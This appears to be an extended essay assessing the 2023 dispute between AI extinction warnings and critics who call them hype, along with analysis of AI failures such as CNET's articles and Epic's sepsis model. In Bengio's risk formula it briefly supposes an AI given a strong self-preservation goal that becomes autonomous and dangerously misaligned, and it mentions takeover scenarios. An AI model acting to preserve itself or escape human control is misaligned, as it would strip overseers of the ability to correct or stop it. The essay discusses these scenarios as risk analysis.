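The complaint about secrecy is fair, and the Future of Life Institute had relied on both companies' work in the pause letter. But a claim that outsiders can't check may still be true, and the extinction statement cites no research at all. Hanna and Bender made an unsupported claim themselves when they wrote that large language models have no understanding, "let alone the ability to reason", and that anyone who suggests otherwise does so purely on faith. Later reasoning systems have made this the hardest part of the article to defend.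 Scientific American reprinted the article in February 2024 under the title "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction".

Bender (2023) took the argument to Congress on 18 October 2023. In *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender*, she told two subcommittees of the House science committee that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term and that talking about automation was clearer. She also explained that ChatGPT seems to understand because people instinctively imagine the point of view of whoever produced the language they encounter, even when a program produced it by choosing likely next words.

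Her example was the Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock replies to questions. If you ask it what to have for lunch and it replies "Signs point to yes", the conversation makes no sense, so you quickly learn to ask only yes-or-no questions. She argued that ChatGPT users do something similar when they word a prompt so that they can read the output as an answer. People who overlook how much of the meaning they supply themselves "can end up concerned with fantasy scenarios".

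Bender called talk of malevolent thinking machines "a deflection and a distraction". She argued that it deflects by placing the potential for harm in the technology rather than in the choices of the people who build and use it, and distracts by pointing lawmakers towards imaginary scenarios and away from harms that are already happening. She therefore wanted the law to require companies to disclose when people are dealing with an automated system and what data it was trained on. She also wanted some person or organisation to be accountable for every output, and a way for people to seek redress when a system harms them.

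"Deflection" reasonably describes people who talk as if AI will arrive and act by itself, but many of those who feared extinction didn't talk like that. The pause letter called for controls on the labs, which implies that the danger results from what the labs choose to do. Bender also described the fear as being that AI might "become sentient and turn on us", although safety researchers had said for years that a system could be dangerous without being conscious.

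### Whose warnings counted

The argument about who was an expert on AI's dangers had started before the statement. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in early May 2023 to speak freely about the technology. In an interview with CNN (2023) on 2 May, Jake Tapper asked him whether he now wished he had done more to support whistleblowers such as Timnit Gebru. Hinton replied that their concerns were rather different from his and "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. He added that it is easier to voice concerns if you leave the company first.

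Whittaker had helped organise Google workers against a military contract and left in 2019. She says the company forced her out, while the company says she chose to go. She called Hinton's interviews a "redemption tour" and said she had not seen him support Gebru, Margaret Mitchell or the organisers when they were taking real risks much earlier in their careers. She told Fast Company she was stunned that anyone could say the harms already falling on Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers were not existential. She took him to mean that they were not existential to him. She agreed that speaking out was easier after leaving, but thought it less effective than joining other employees in refusing to do the work.

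Hinton and Whittaker used "existential" in different senses. Hinton meant a threat to humanity, which makes his remark close to a truism, since wrongful arrests and biased hiring will not end the species. The harms Whittaker listed plainly qualify in her sense, a threat to somebody's life or livelihood. But Tapper had asked Hinton whether he should have backed his colleagues, and the seriousness of his own concerns doesn't answer that. The likelihood of each harm also matters, and Hinton compared how bad the outcomes would be without mentioning that one of them was already happening.

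Six days after the interview, Gebru and fifteen other women and non-binary people who worked on technology and human rights replied in Free Press's *Open letter to News Media and Policy Makers* (2023). They rejected the premise that "only wealthy white men get to decide what constitutes an existential threat". They wrote that the risk is already existential for a refugee who loses the right to asylum because of racism built into border systems, or for someone who loses access to vital financial services because of encoded bias. They complained that technology executives and their public relations departments had defined the coverage of AI's dangers for too long, while people who had lost jobs or gone into exile for speaking out were marginalized.

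The letter's sixteen signatories wanted reporters and officials to consult more people, starting with the communities that the technology harms most. They never claimed that Hinton was wrong about superintelligence, so someone who fully shared his fear could have signed it too.

The journal Nature made the same complaint in a June 2023 editorial. According to the passage the AI Now Institute republished, the editors thought doomsday talk let a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation about AI risk and regulation. They quoted the institute's director, Amba Kak, who said the industry's open letters were drawing boundaries around "who counts as an expert in this conversation".

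They also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine drives nations to compete for it. Competition attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation, which suits technology firms. Meanwhile, an actual race to build military AI was already raising the risk of catastrophic conflict. Hinton had told CNN nearly the opposite. He thought countries would keep competing over ordinary military uses, but the United States and China might agree to prevent an AI takeover because everyone would lose, as in a nuclear war. Both effects can occur together, as they did in the nuclear age, which produced an arms race and treaties.

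The philosopher Huw Price, another signatory of the pause letter, and the historian Matthew Connelly, who directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). They thought it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. Their more serious complaint was that the editors had dismissed the risk as "fearmongering narratives" without the expertise to rule it out.

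Price and Connelly's rule was that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while engineers put the real figure at about 1 in 100. In 1986 engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals for the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that the seals might fail in the cold. Thiokol's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the Challenger's crew of seven died. Price and Connelly suggested commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very rough upper limit on the risk we should accept from an AI that threatens the whole species. Nobody had shown that the risk was anywhere near that low.

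They also warned that people with interests at stake will attack the motives of those who bring bad news, and advised decision makers to ignore such attacks unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. By that test, the hype charge is worth considering when it is made against Altman, whose company sells AI products, but deserves much less weight when it is made against a university professor. The rule also protects Gebru and her colleagues, who were experts with an unwelcome message too.

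This argument is hard to answer if we only ask whether the risk deserves attention, but it doesn't establish how much attention the risk deserves. Many speculative dangers would meet a threshold of 1 in 10 million, and somebody would still have to decide which to work on first, as Richards and colleagues had pointed out.

### Bengio's replies

Bengio answered the critics at more length than any other prominent signatory. He had also worked on some of their concerns. He had helped start the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI, and had written about discrimination and about the concentration of power in a few companies. In June 2023 he published a long list of objections with his replies. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, began by asking readers to estimate four probabilities, all on the assumption that governments bring in no relevant regulation:

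- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: if so, someone will instruct it in ways that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong goal of preserving itself.
- D: if B or C happens, existing defences will protect us.

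The risk of catastrophe is roughly P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)). If B and C are independent, the part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of them happens. Someone who puts 50% on each of the four gets a risk of about 19%. Someone who puts 10% on A, B and C and 90% on the defences gets about 0.2%, a hundred times less.

The formula makes it easier to see where the critics differed from Bengio. Whittaker saw no evidence for A. Richards and colleagues relied mostly on D, because they expected people to have many chances to step in. Bengio's calculation already included the "rogue human" that Lazar and colleagues feared, as B. B and C both concern what a person tells the machine to do, so Bender's word "deflection" does not fit Bengio well.

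One objection on Bengio's list was that talk of superhuman AI is just hype that serves a clique of experts and a few companies. Bengio replied that he was not sure superhuman AI was close and hoped it was decades away, but given the recent rate of progress, he saw a significant chance that researchers would find the missing pieces within a decade. He also agreed with the critics that policies against catastrophe must not add to an "already unfair concentration of power".

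This reply addresses whether the fear is reasonable but not whether companies profit from it. Bengio's account of how he changed his mind is more relevant to the question of motive. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures and found some. Over the next month or two it impressed him more and more, and he cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he described how painful it was to think that the work he had built his career on might be destructive, which seems an unlikely way to promote it.

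In the same essay, Bengio objected to critics who ridicule other people's views as science fiction. Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute had done something similar in May, when they answered Hinton by warning of "sci-fi" that is "dressed up as science" (Mittelstadt and Wachter, 2023). Bengio pointed out that nuclear power and spaceflight were once science fiction too. But he was just as critical of people who say they are certain that doom is coming, and he asked both sides to admit that they might be wrong.

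He called the charge of distraction "a very important point", but answered that climate change is already causing droughts and nobody thinks this is a reason to ignore the sea level rises that will come later. He also argued that the two kinds of risk require many of the same measures, such as audits, oversight and tests for potential harm. The comparison is good but imperfect. Cutting emissions helps with both droughts and rising seas because they have the same cause, whereas audits of a hiring program may do nothing about a superintelligence. Hendrycks similarly told Popular Science that it would be reckless to ignore present harms or to attend only to them.

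Bengio wrote that the attention to existential risk was speeding up political discussion of regulation and "helping the cause of addressing current AI harms more than any other previous attempt". As evidence, he cited recent declarations by Joe Biden and by Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister. By contrast, Hanna and Bender described AI executives meeting Biden that same summer to make "toothless voluntary commitments" that hinted at an apocalypse and left out the harms people were already suffering.

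## The argument that doom warnings sell AI

In 2023 most critics made the hype charge in only a sentence or two, in a post or to a reporter. The full argument has four steps. First, language models produce text without understanding it. Second, people who warn of an AI takeover describe these programs as minds, or as programs that will soon become minds. Third, that description impresses customers, investors, recruits and officials. Fourth, it shifts responsibility from the company to the machine. Emily Bender has argued for all four at various times, and Alex Hanna, Timnit Gebru and others have argued for some of them.

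The argument depends heavily on the claim that language models don't understand language, because if they really were developing into minds, saying so might be good publicity but wouldn't be hype.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, argued for that claim in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), two years before ChatGPT. ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding.) According to the essay *To Dissect an Octopus*, the paper grew out of a long Twitter argument in 2018. It won a prize at one of the field's main conferences.

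Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, written M ⊆ E × I. This is a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, roughly what a speaker could use e to get across. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. Knowing the dictionary sense of the words helps but often isn't enough. If a photographer asks you to "do a Napoleon", you have to work out that this means tucking a hand inside your coat.

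They use "language model" to mean any system trained only to predict strings of text. Its training data contain plenty of e but no i, so they conclude that it can't learn which e goes with which i, however much text it gets.

In the octopus thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph over an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He has never seen the islands and knows no English, but he is very good at spotting statistical patterns. He notices that some words turn up in similar places, and in time he can predict how B will answer almost anything A sends. One day he gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A as if he were B.

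O manages small talk, because his replies only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but he remembers that B used to answer similarly worded messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so he sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because she assumes that B has read her instructions and thinks well of them, and nothing O has done justifies either assumption.

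Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make them into a weapon. O can't help, because a stock reply won't answer the question. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the question.

Bender and Koller added a narrower test, since one might object that designing a weapon takes ingenuity as well as vocabulary. They imagine training a model on all the well-formed code in the programming language Java on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, without ever showing it what any program does when it runs, and then asking it to run one. The meaning of a Java program is just a function from inputs to outputs, so it is clear what the model lacks. They admit that the test is ridiculous, and that it is unfair because the training data leaves out what is being tested, but they think English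 training text leaves out meaning in the same way.

### Why readers find meaning anyway

Bender told Congress that people imagine a point of view behind any language they encounter, which would explain why the machine's text reads so well even if the machine means nothing by it. In *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender and colleagues had written that coherence is "in the eye of the beholder". They traced the habit of imagining a point of view to ordinary conversation, in which each person keeps track of what the other knows, believes and is trying to say. We do the same with authors we have never met, building a partial picture of who they are and what they take for granted.

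They reproduce an example from two researchers who study extremism. Given a prompt about the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary company, GPT-3 produced a neat series of questions and answers, including a long paragraph on the group leader's career, with dates, postings and where he now lives. It is very hard to read such a paragraph without imagining that somebody looked these things up.

Older evidence that people read understanding into fluent text comes from the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT built ELIZA, a chatbot that mostly turned people's statements back into questions, as some psychotherapists do. According to Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* (2025), he chose that style because it is one of the few kinds of conversation in which the machine doesn't need to know anything about the world. People grew attached to ELIZA even when they knew it was a program. So fluent text, by itself,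 is poor evidence of understanding. But this is only a warning against inferring understanding from fluency alone. People make the same inference about each other, and they are usually right.

*Stochastic Parrots* also proposes, in a footnote, a test for telling real communicative intent from output that a developer has merely steered towards a topic. The test is whether the system, or the organization deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. This is a good question to ask a company but an odd test of understanding, since four-year-olds understand a great deal even though they are accountable for very little.

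### Objections to the octopus argument

The simplest objection is that chatbots have had more than text to learn from. Bender and Koller accepted this kind of objection in advance. They wrote that their argument doesn't cover systems trained on tasks that specify how pieces of text relate in meaning, and that a model could conceivably learn meaning from text paired with photos, or from dialogues that record whether the speakers succeeded. When colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short programs that specify what output another program should give, Bender and Koller agreed that a learner equipped to recognize these tests could conceivably learn what Java means.

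Developers now train models by automatically checking whether their code works and rewarding them when it does. These checks come very close to what was missing from the Java test, so by Bender and Koller's definition, a model trained this way could learn the meaning of at least some code. In an October 2025 KQED interview, *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender still described the core of ChatGPT or Claude as a system for modeling which bits of words go with which others. That description leaves out this training.

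Another objection is that it doesn't matter much that a model sees only text. On one well-known view in the philosophy of language, a word's meaning consists largely of its connections to other words and the inferences it supports. For example, nobody has seen a prime number, but we understand "prime" by knowing what follows from a number being prime. On this view, a model that has learned that coconuts are hard, grow on palms and hurt people they fall on has learned a good part of what "coconut" means.

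Bender and Koller replied that connections among words are at best a kind of "deep syntax", and that equating them with meaning ignores the purpose of language, which is to communicate an intent to someone. Defenders of this objection often quote the slogan that meaning is use. Bender and Koller answered that "use" there refers to what people do with words in the world, and that word patterns in a collection of text only reflect that use.

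In *ChatGP-why*, a talk for students, Bender (2023) offered a new thought experiment. You are alone in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time and food, and someone has removed every book that contains pictures or any language other than Thai. Bender asks whether you could learn Thai. You might look for a translation of a book you already know well, but that works only because you bring in outside knowledge, and she thinks the same is true of every strategy that works.

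I̶t is a good thought experiment, and most people's first reaction is probably that they would fail.

That reaction is a less reliable guide to what a machine could extract from billions of pages, since none of us has read on that scale. Bender and Koller say the quantity of text doesn't matter. But some programs learn to translate between two languages from separate texts, with no paired sentences. If these ever matched programs trained on real translations, Bender and Koller wrote, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation turns out not to require understanding.

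That last reply weakens the hype argument. If a machine can translate accurately without understanding either language, we can infer much less about what it can't do from its lack of understanding.

A different objection draws on the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms, because he had learned it from a community in which some people could tell. O learned "coconut" from A and B in much the same way. Bender would probably give the answer in *Stochastic Parrots*, that a model has no communicative intent and so isn't using the word to refer to anything. The question then is whether a program can have intentions. The octopus example doesn't help much with that, because O has many intentions. He is lonely and wants company, and he deliberately deceives A. He is also rather dangerous to her, even though he doesn't understand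 anything she says.

Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They argued that people constantly come up with new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears and explain how to build a catapult. Perhaps their training included more than form, in which case the octopus argument doesn't apply to them, or perhaps useful answers never required understanding. Either way, the argument no longer gives much reason to think that such systems must stay weak. *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review of *The AI Con*, complains that the book's picture of AI would have been accurate enough in 2020.

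None of this shows that language models understand language as people do. Even if Bender is right that they don't, they could still be capable of serious harm. She and her colleagues warned in 2021 that text with no meaning behind it could spread abuse and stereotypes.

### From a warning to a sale

The next step in the argument concerns how people who fear a takeover talk about AI. The pause letter's phrase "digital minds" is the obvious example, but the extinction statement contains nothing like it, so this step needs further support. Bender provided it in the KQED interview, where she complained of "citations to the future", meaning excusing a product's faults because of what it will supposedly do later. Nobody, she said, defends a car that gets 35 miles to the gallon on the grounds that a later one will get 50. If people judge AI this way, a warning about a future system can raise their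 opinion of the current one, even if the warning never mentions the current one.

*The AI Con* opens with a similar case. In late 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, asked guests at an AI forum for their "p(doom)", the probability they assign to AI ending in catastrophe. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna think the notation makes a fantasy look like a measurement. The wide range suggests that the guests were not basing their estimates on an agreed body of data, but not that the right number is zero.

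When Marketplace asked Bender about the idea that AI could turn evil and take over, she called it "a large distraction and a sales technique". The interview, *Do we have an AI hype problem?* (2023), was published less than two weeks after the pause letter.

Bender and Hanna, like Calo, think that customers buy AI because they fear being left behind, and *The AI Con* extends the point to investors. It reports that venture capitalists put $27.1 billion into AI and machine learning companies in the second quarter of 2024, nearly half of all they invested. But investors had also been hearing promises of enormous profits, and the figure doesn't separate the effect of frightening predictions from that of optimistic ones or of products people wanted to use.

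There is better evidence that officials listened. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil note in *AI going rogue?* (2026) that a speech to the European Parliament echoed the extinction statement, and that the European Commission later picked Yoshua Bengio to chair one of the groups drafting its code of practice for AI. But a code of practice is a set of obligations, which companies selling a product don't usually want. Eliezer Yudkowsky's early warnings about superintelligence also brought the major labs talented staff, whether or not he intended this, because some people who accepted the warnings went to work there hoping to make the labs safer.

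The last step, about responsibility, is the same complaint that Bender and her co-authors had made about the pause letter's reference to "machines". She made it again in 2025, telling KQED that people call AI "thirsty" when they mean that companies are using a lot of water.

Predicting a catastrophe may not protect a company from blame, though. In an injury lawsuit, it usually matters whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. An executive who has publicly said that the product might kill everyone will have trouble arguing that the harm was unforeseeable.

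### Effect, motive and truth

People who call doom warnings hype may be claiming that the warnings help to sell AI, that people issue them to sell AI, or that the danger isn't real. These claims are easy to confuse, and *The AI Con* makes all three within a few pages. Bender and Hanna write that talk of science-fiction dangers makes the people building AI look powerful, that the language of p(doom) is "a ruse", and that the estimates rest on fantasy.

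The claim about effect is the most modest. It concerns how warnings affect the thinking of customers and investors, and it could be true even of a completely honest warning. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* separates effect from motive better than most. It observes that Elon Musk and the cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried kept their names in the press and looked like futurist gurus by sounding the alarm, but adds that "they might actually believe it, too."

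The claim about motive requires evidence about particular people, and it will be true of some and false of others. Bender and Hanna partly abandon it when they write that the people selling AI sometimes seem to believe their own marketing, and that what matters is that they can sell it that way. On that view, the word "con" in their title is a little unfair to some of the accused, because a con involves deliberate deception.

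Some critics deny the danger outright. The website of The AI Con quotes Hanna telling Business Insider in October 2024 that the idea of a masterful AI taking over the world is "bullshit". She expected an AI dystopia in which employers lay off full-time workers because of promises about AI tools, then hire them back for less.

The danger could be real even if the warnings sell AI and the people issuing them want to sell it. Horgan (2026), one of the critics, likens AI moguls to mobsters running a protection racket, who offer to protect people from a threat that they create. The comparison appears in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, a report on a talk Bender gave that April. Racketeers create the threat to profit from it, but the threat is still real, and shopkeepers pay because the racketeers can burn down their shops.

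A bad motive makes a warning weaker evidence. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a danger is real after someone warns of it are the earlier odds multiplied by P(warning if real) / P(warning if unreal). If an AI executive would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, because it is good for business, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who thought the danger had a 5% chance of being real before the executive spoke should still think so afterward.

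For executives' warnings to lower the probability that the danger is real, a critic would have to show that executives are more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is. That could be true, since an executive who was truly frightened might stop building AI. But the critic would need evidence for it, and it wouldn't apply to warnings from people who have no AI to sell. A critic who wants to conclude that the danger is unreal therefore needs a separate argument about what AI can do. The octopus argument was the best candidate, but it is not strong enough to support that conclusion.

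The argument that extinction warnings are hype requires only that the warnings exaggerate and promote AI products, so it does not depend on the speaker's motive. In that form it is a reasonable hypothesis, and it could apply to someone who sincerely believes the warning.

### Boosters and doomers

Bender and Hanna call people who think AI will solve our problems "boosters" and people who think it will kill us "doomers". Newspapers tend to present the two groups as opposite ends of a spectrum. In the KQED interview, Bender said that both believe AI is real, imminent and inevitable, and that they hold the same position "with just a different twist at the end".

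This is a fair complaint about the news coverage. If a debate includes only people who think superintelligence will be wonderful and people who think it will be terrible, nobody is left to ask whether it is coming. Both camps believe AI could become extremely powerful.

"Inevitable" is a poor description of many doomers' views, though, since people who ask governments to stop the largest training runs presumably think that governments could stop them. "Imminent" doesn't fit all of them either, because some signatories of the extinction statement thought superhuman AI might be decades away. The different twist at the end is also a rather large one. A villager who warns that a proposed dam upstream will burst is not helping to sell it, even though he agrees with the engineer who wants to build it that it will hold a great deal of water.

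Hanna added that boosters and doomers are often the same people or move in the same circles. Her example was *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast with two endings, in one of which AI wipes out humanity. She said that its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, works at OpenAI, but he had resigned in 2024. Her other claim is better supported: many people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, do so inside AI companies. Their jobs give them a stake in the industry, and they seldom oppose building AI altogether.

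### The TESCREAL paper

In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres proposed an origin for the belief that boosters and doomers may share. They had coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for the news site Truthdig, according to the site's article *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

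The early items on the list are movements that hope to use technology to transform human beings or reach the stars. Rationalism here means the online community that grew around Yudkowsky's writing, and effective altruism tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Gebru and Torres group the movements together because their members, ideas and donors overlap.

Gebru and Torres asked why so many people treat building artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an obvious goal. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page introducing their paper, they trace the values behind much of this effort to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. Both movements promise a better future through superior intelligence, and Gebru and Torres think the AGI movement has also inherited some of the eugenicists' prejudices. They argue that doomers and the "accelerationists"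 who want AI as fast as possible share a vision of a technological utopia but disagree about how likely humanity is to survive the attempt to reach it.

This is a theory about sincere believers, so it fits badly with the charge that people issue the warnings as marketing. Someone who has worried about superintelligence for twenty years because of an ideology did not start worrying in order to sell chatbots. A critic can reconcile the two by arguing that ideology may explain why certain people came to believe in superintelligence, while money may explain why those people, rather than others, ended up with large laboratories and influence with senators. That is plausible, but it replaces the charge of deliberate marketing with one about whom investors choose to fund.

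The history also can't show whether the fear is justified, because people can reach a true belief through a disreputable tradition. The theory doesn't explain every warning either. Bengio, for example, changed his mind late in a career spent on neural networks, and he says ChatGPT was the reason.

Gebru and Torres also argue, separately from their claims about ancestry, that nobody can properly test AGI for safety. Engineers test a bridge or a medical device against a specification of what it is for, but AGI is supposed to do everything, so it has no such specification. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, includes this point. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems for defined tasks instead. Many of the people they criticize would agree that nobody knows how to show that AGI is safe, and some of them want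 to stop building it for that reason.

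## AI as unreliable automation

Critics describe AI as a collection of tools for automating particular jobs, rather than as a "digital mind". They argue that many of these tools work badly and that the people who sell and use them are responsible for the results. Gebru and Torres's advice to build systems for defined tasks is part of this wider account.

### Bender's questions

Bender prefers the word "automation" because it makes people ask what is being automated. At a congressional roundtable in September 2023, she said that "AI" makes some automation sound magical and is "a way to dodge accountability", according to *Opening remarks on AI in the Workplace* (2024).

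In her testimony to Congress the next month, Bender listed questions to ask about any such system. What does it automate? Who is automating that, and why? Who benefits? How well does it work for this particular use? Whom does it harm, and what recourse do they need? Who is accountable for how it functions? Which existing regulations already apply to the activity?

She also separated six kinds of automation that people call AI:

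- decision systems, which help officials set bail, approve loans, sort CVs or allocate benefits
- classifiers, which may keep a camera focused on a face or pick a face out of a crowd for the police
- recommender systems, which choose what appears in a social media feed
- interfaces to human labour, such as Uber and Amazon Mechanical Turk
- translators between formats, for example from speech to text or from English to computer code
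- "synthetic media machines" such as ChatGPT, which produce text, images, video or audio from a prompt

Bender included Uber, even though people do the driving, because such services let a customer's software call on workers almost as if they were software too.

The list is useful because we can learn little about one kind of system from evidence about another. A formula that scores defendants for bail has almost nothing in common with ChatGPT except the label "AI". A company that sells the formula under that label therefore gains prestige it hasn't earned, but a critic who cites the formula's mistakes as evidence about ChatGPT makes a similar error.

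AI agents fit the list badly because a single agent can do several of the jobs on it. For example, an agent might read a customer's email, write a program, run it and send a reply. Most of Bender's questions still apply to agents, especially the one about accountability. But "What does it automate?" is harder to answer when the user sets only a goal and the agent chooses the steps.

### The functionality taxonomy

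Raji and colleagues had complained in 2022 that scholars and lawmakers who worried about AI usually took for granted that the products worked. People who write fairness rules, for example, often assume that a hiring program can pick good employees and consider only whether it treats groups equally. They thought the fear of losing control of a superior machine rested on the same assumption. If the danger is that AI will work too well, they wrote, "it is a necessary precondition that it works at all".

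"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" draws on a database of more than 800 incidents that journalists helped compile. It analyzes 283 cases between 2012 and 2021 in which a product sold as AI or "data-driven" failed and someone reported harm as a result. The paper labels each case by what went wrong and groups the labels into four classes.

Some products are designed for impossible tasks. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would predict from a picture of someone's face whether they were a criminal, "with no racial bias". Raji and colleagues argue that faces contain no such information. The only pattern a program could find would reflect society's bias in labeling people criminals, so better data or programming wouldn't help.

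Engineering failures happen when a workable idea is badly designed, carelessly carried out or lacks safeguards. In 2011 Idaho tried to build a formula to set limits on Medicaid assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. When some of them reported sudden, drastic cuts, the American Civil Liberties Union asked how the state had calculated the new limits and learned that the method was a trade secret. A class action forced the state to disclose the formula. Its developers had thrown out two-thirds of their historical records because of errors and data that made no sense, then built the formula on the rest. Even the officials who reviewed appeals felt they had no authority to question its results.

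Other systems fail only after deployment, when conditions change, someone attacks them, or people use them in ways the designers didn't plan for. The Las Vegas police used "non-suitable" photographs in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches, which made false matches much more likely. Raji and colleagues blame the product as well as the police, because the designers could have built in a warning.

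The last class, communication failures, covers false or misleading claims. The startup ScaleFactor attracted investors by saying its AI would do small businesses' accounts. Former employees said dozens of accountants in Texas and the Philippines did most of the work by hand. Some customers received books full of errors and had to hire accountants again.

The collection shows many ways AI can fail, but it cannot be used to estimate how often AI fails, because a database of incidents leaves out the products that worked. Most of its entries are classifiers and scoring formulas from before ChatGPT. It is therefore much stronger evidence that institutions buy and use broken AI than for any claim about the limits of later language models.

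Safety researchers have adopted part of this work. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which Bengio chaired, reproduces the taxonomy and counts malfunctioning products among the risks of general-purpose AI. But Raji and colleagues use "impossible" for tasks that no system could ever do, while the interim report uses it for tasks that exceed a particular system's abilities, which the next model may be able to do.

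### CNET's articles and Epic's sepsis alert

In January 2023 the technology site CNET admitted that it had published 77 financial articles written with an in-house AI tool. It had to correct 41 of them, according to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*. *CNET Publishes AI-Written Articles* (Fogden, 2023) notes that one article told readers $10,000 in a savings account at 3% would earn $10,300 in a year, when the correct figure is $300. Other articles contained phrases copied from elsewhere.

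CNET's editor said that only a small number of the 41 corrected articles, out of 77 in total, needed substantial correction, so the count makes the errors seem worse than they were. Some of the others had only vague wording or an incomplete company name. Nobody reported how many corrections a similar audit of human-written articles would have produced. Still, an editor was supposed to check each article, and Engadget reasonably blamed the editors for the copying.

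CNET paused the tool and then changed it. According to MediaPost's *CNET Retools Its AI Content Process*, the new version had better checks for plagiarism and a score for how human the writing sounded, though that score would not have caught the savings account error.

The other case involved a model that scored hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic Systems, which makes health record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. It had looked accurate in internal tests, but an outside validation in 2021 found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases while giving doctors many false alerts. Narayanan and Kapoor explain part of the failure in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do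 when they suspect sepsis, so the model was partly predicting what they already knew.

The accuracy of Epic's first sepsis model varied widely between hospitals. A common measure of such models is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Outside studies found values from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital that installed the model without testing it locally could have had a fairly good tool or a useless one.

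Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals could tune to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 visits to four health systems. The new one did better at all four, scoring between 0.82 and 0.92 where the old one scored between 0.65 and 0.84. But when they set the alert to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Doctors would therefore get roughly three to seven false alarms for each real one. (Sepsis is rare, which makes some false alarms unavoidable.)

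The critics' remedy worked at least partly in this case. Outsiders evaluated the product and found it inadequate, and the company improved it. But in August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor use the sepsis alert to argue that AI will spread slowly wherever mistakes are costly. They call AI a "normal" technology, a term they also apply to technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They mean that AI is a tool, that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that it will probably change society over decades.

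*AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a method, such as the language model, from the products companies build with it, people's and firms' decisions to use those products, and the products' spread through society. Inventions can come quickly without speeding up the later stages. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only when they reorganized their buildings and work around the production line.

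Narayanan and Kapoor found a similar delay in AI. They had compiled about 50 uses of software to predict individuals' behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

That survey is more than two years old, and few respondents had an AI agent. Programmers have also adopted AI faster than the theory might suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor's own research group has since noted that coding assistants were widely adopted despite being imperfectly reliable, because programmers review the output before it takes effect.

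They attribute slow adoption mainly to safety demands and to the time people and organisations need to change how they work. Before that, a gap between capability and reliability delays companies in turning a method into a working product. Capability is whether a system can do a task, and reliability is whether it does so consistently and fails only in ways that people can foresee and limit. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned superhuman chess through self-play in hours because losing a practice game harms no one. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades because they had to learn on roads, where mistakes can kill people.

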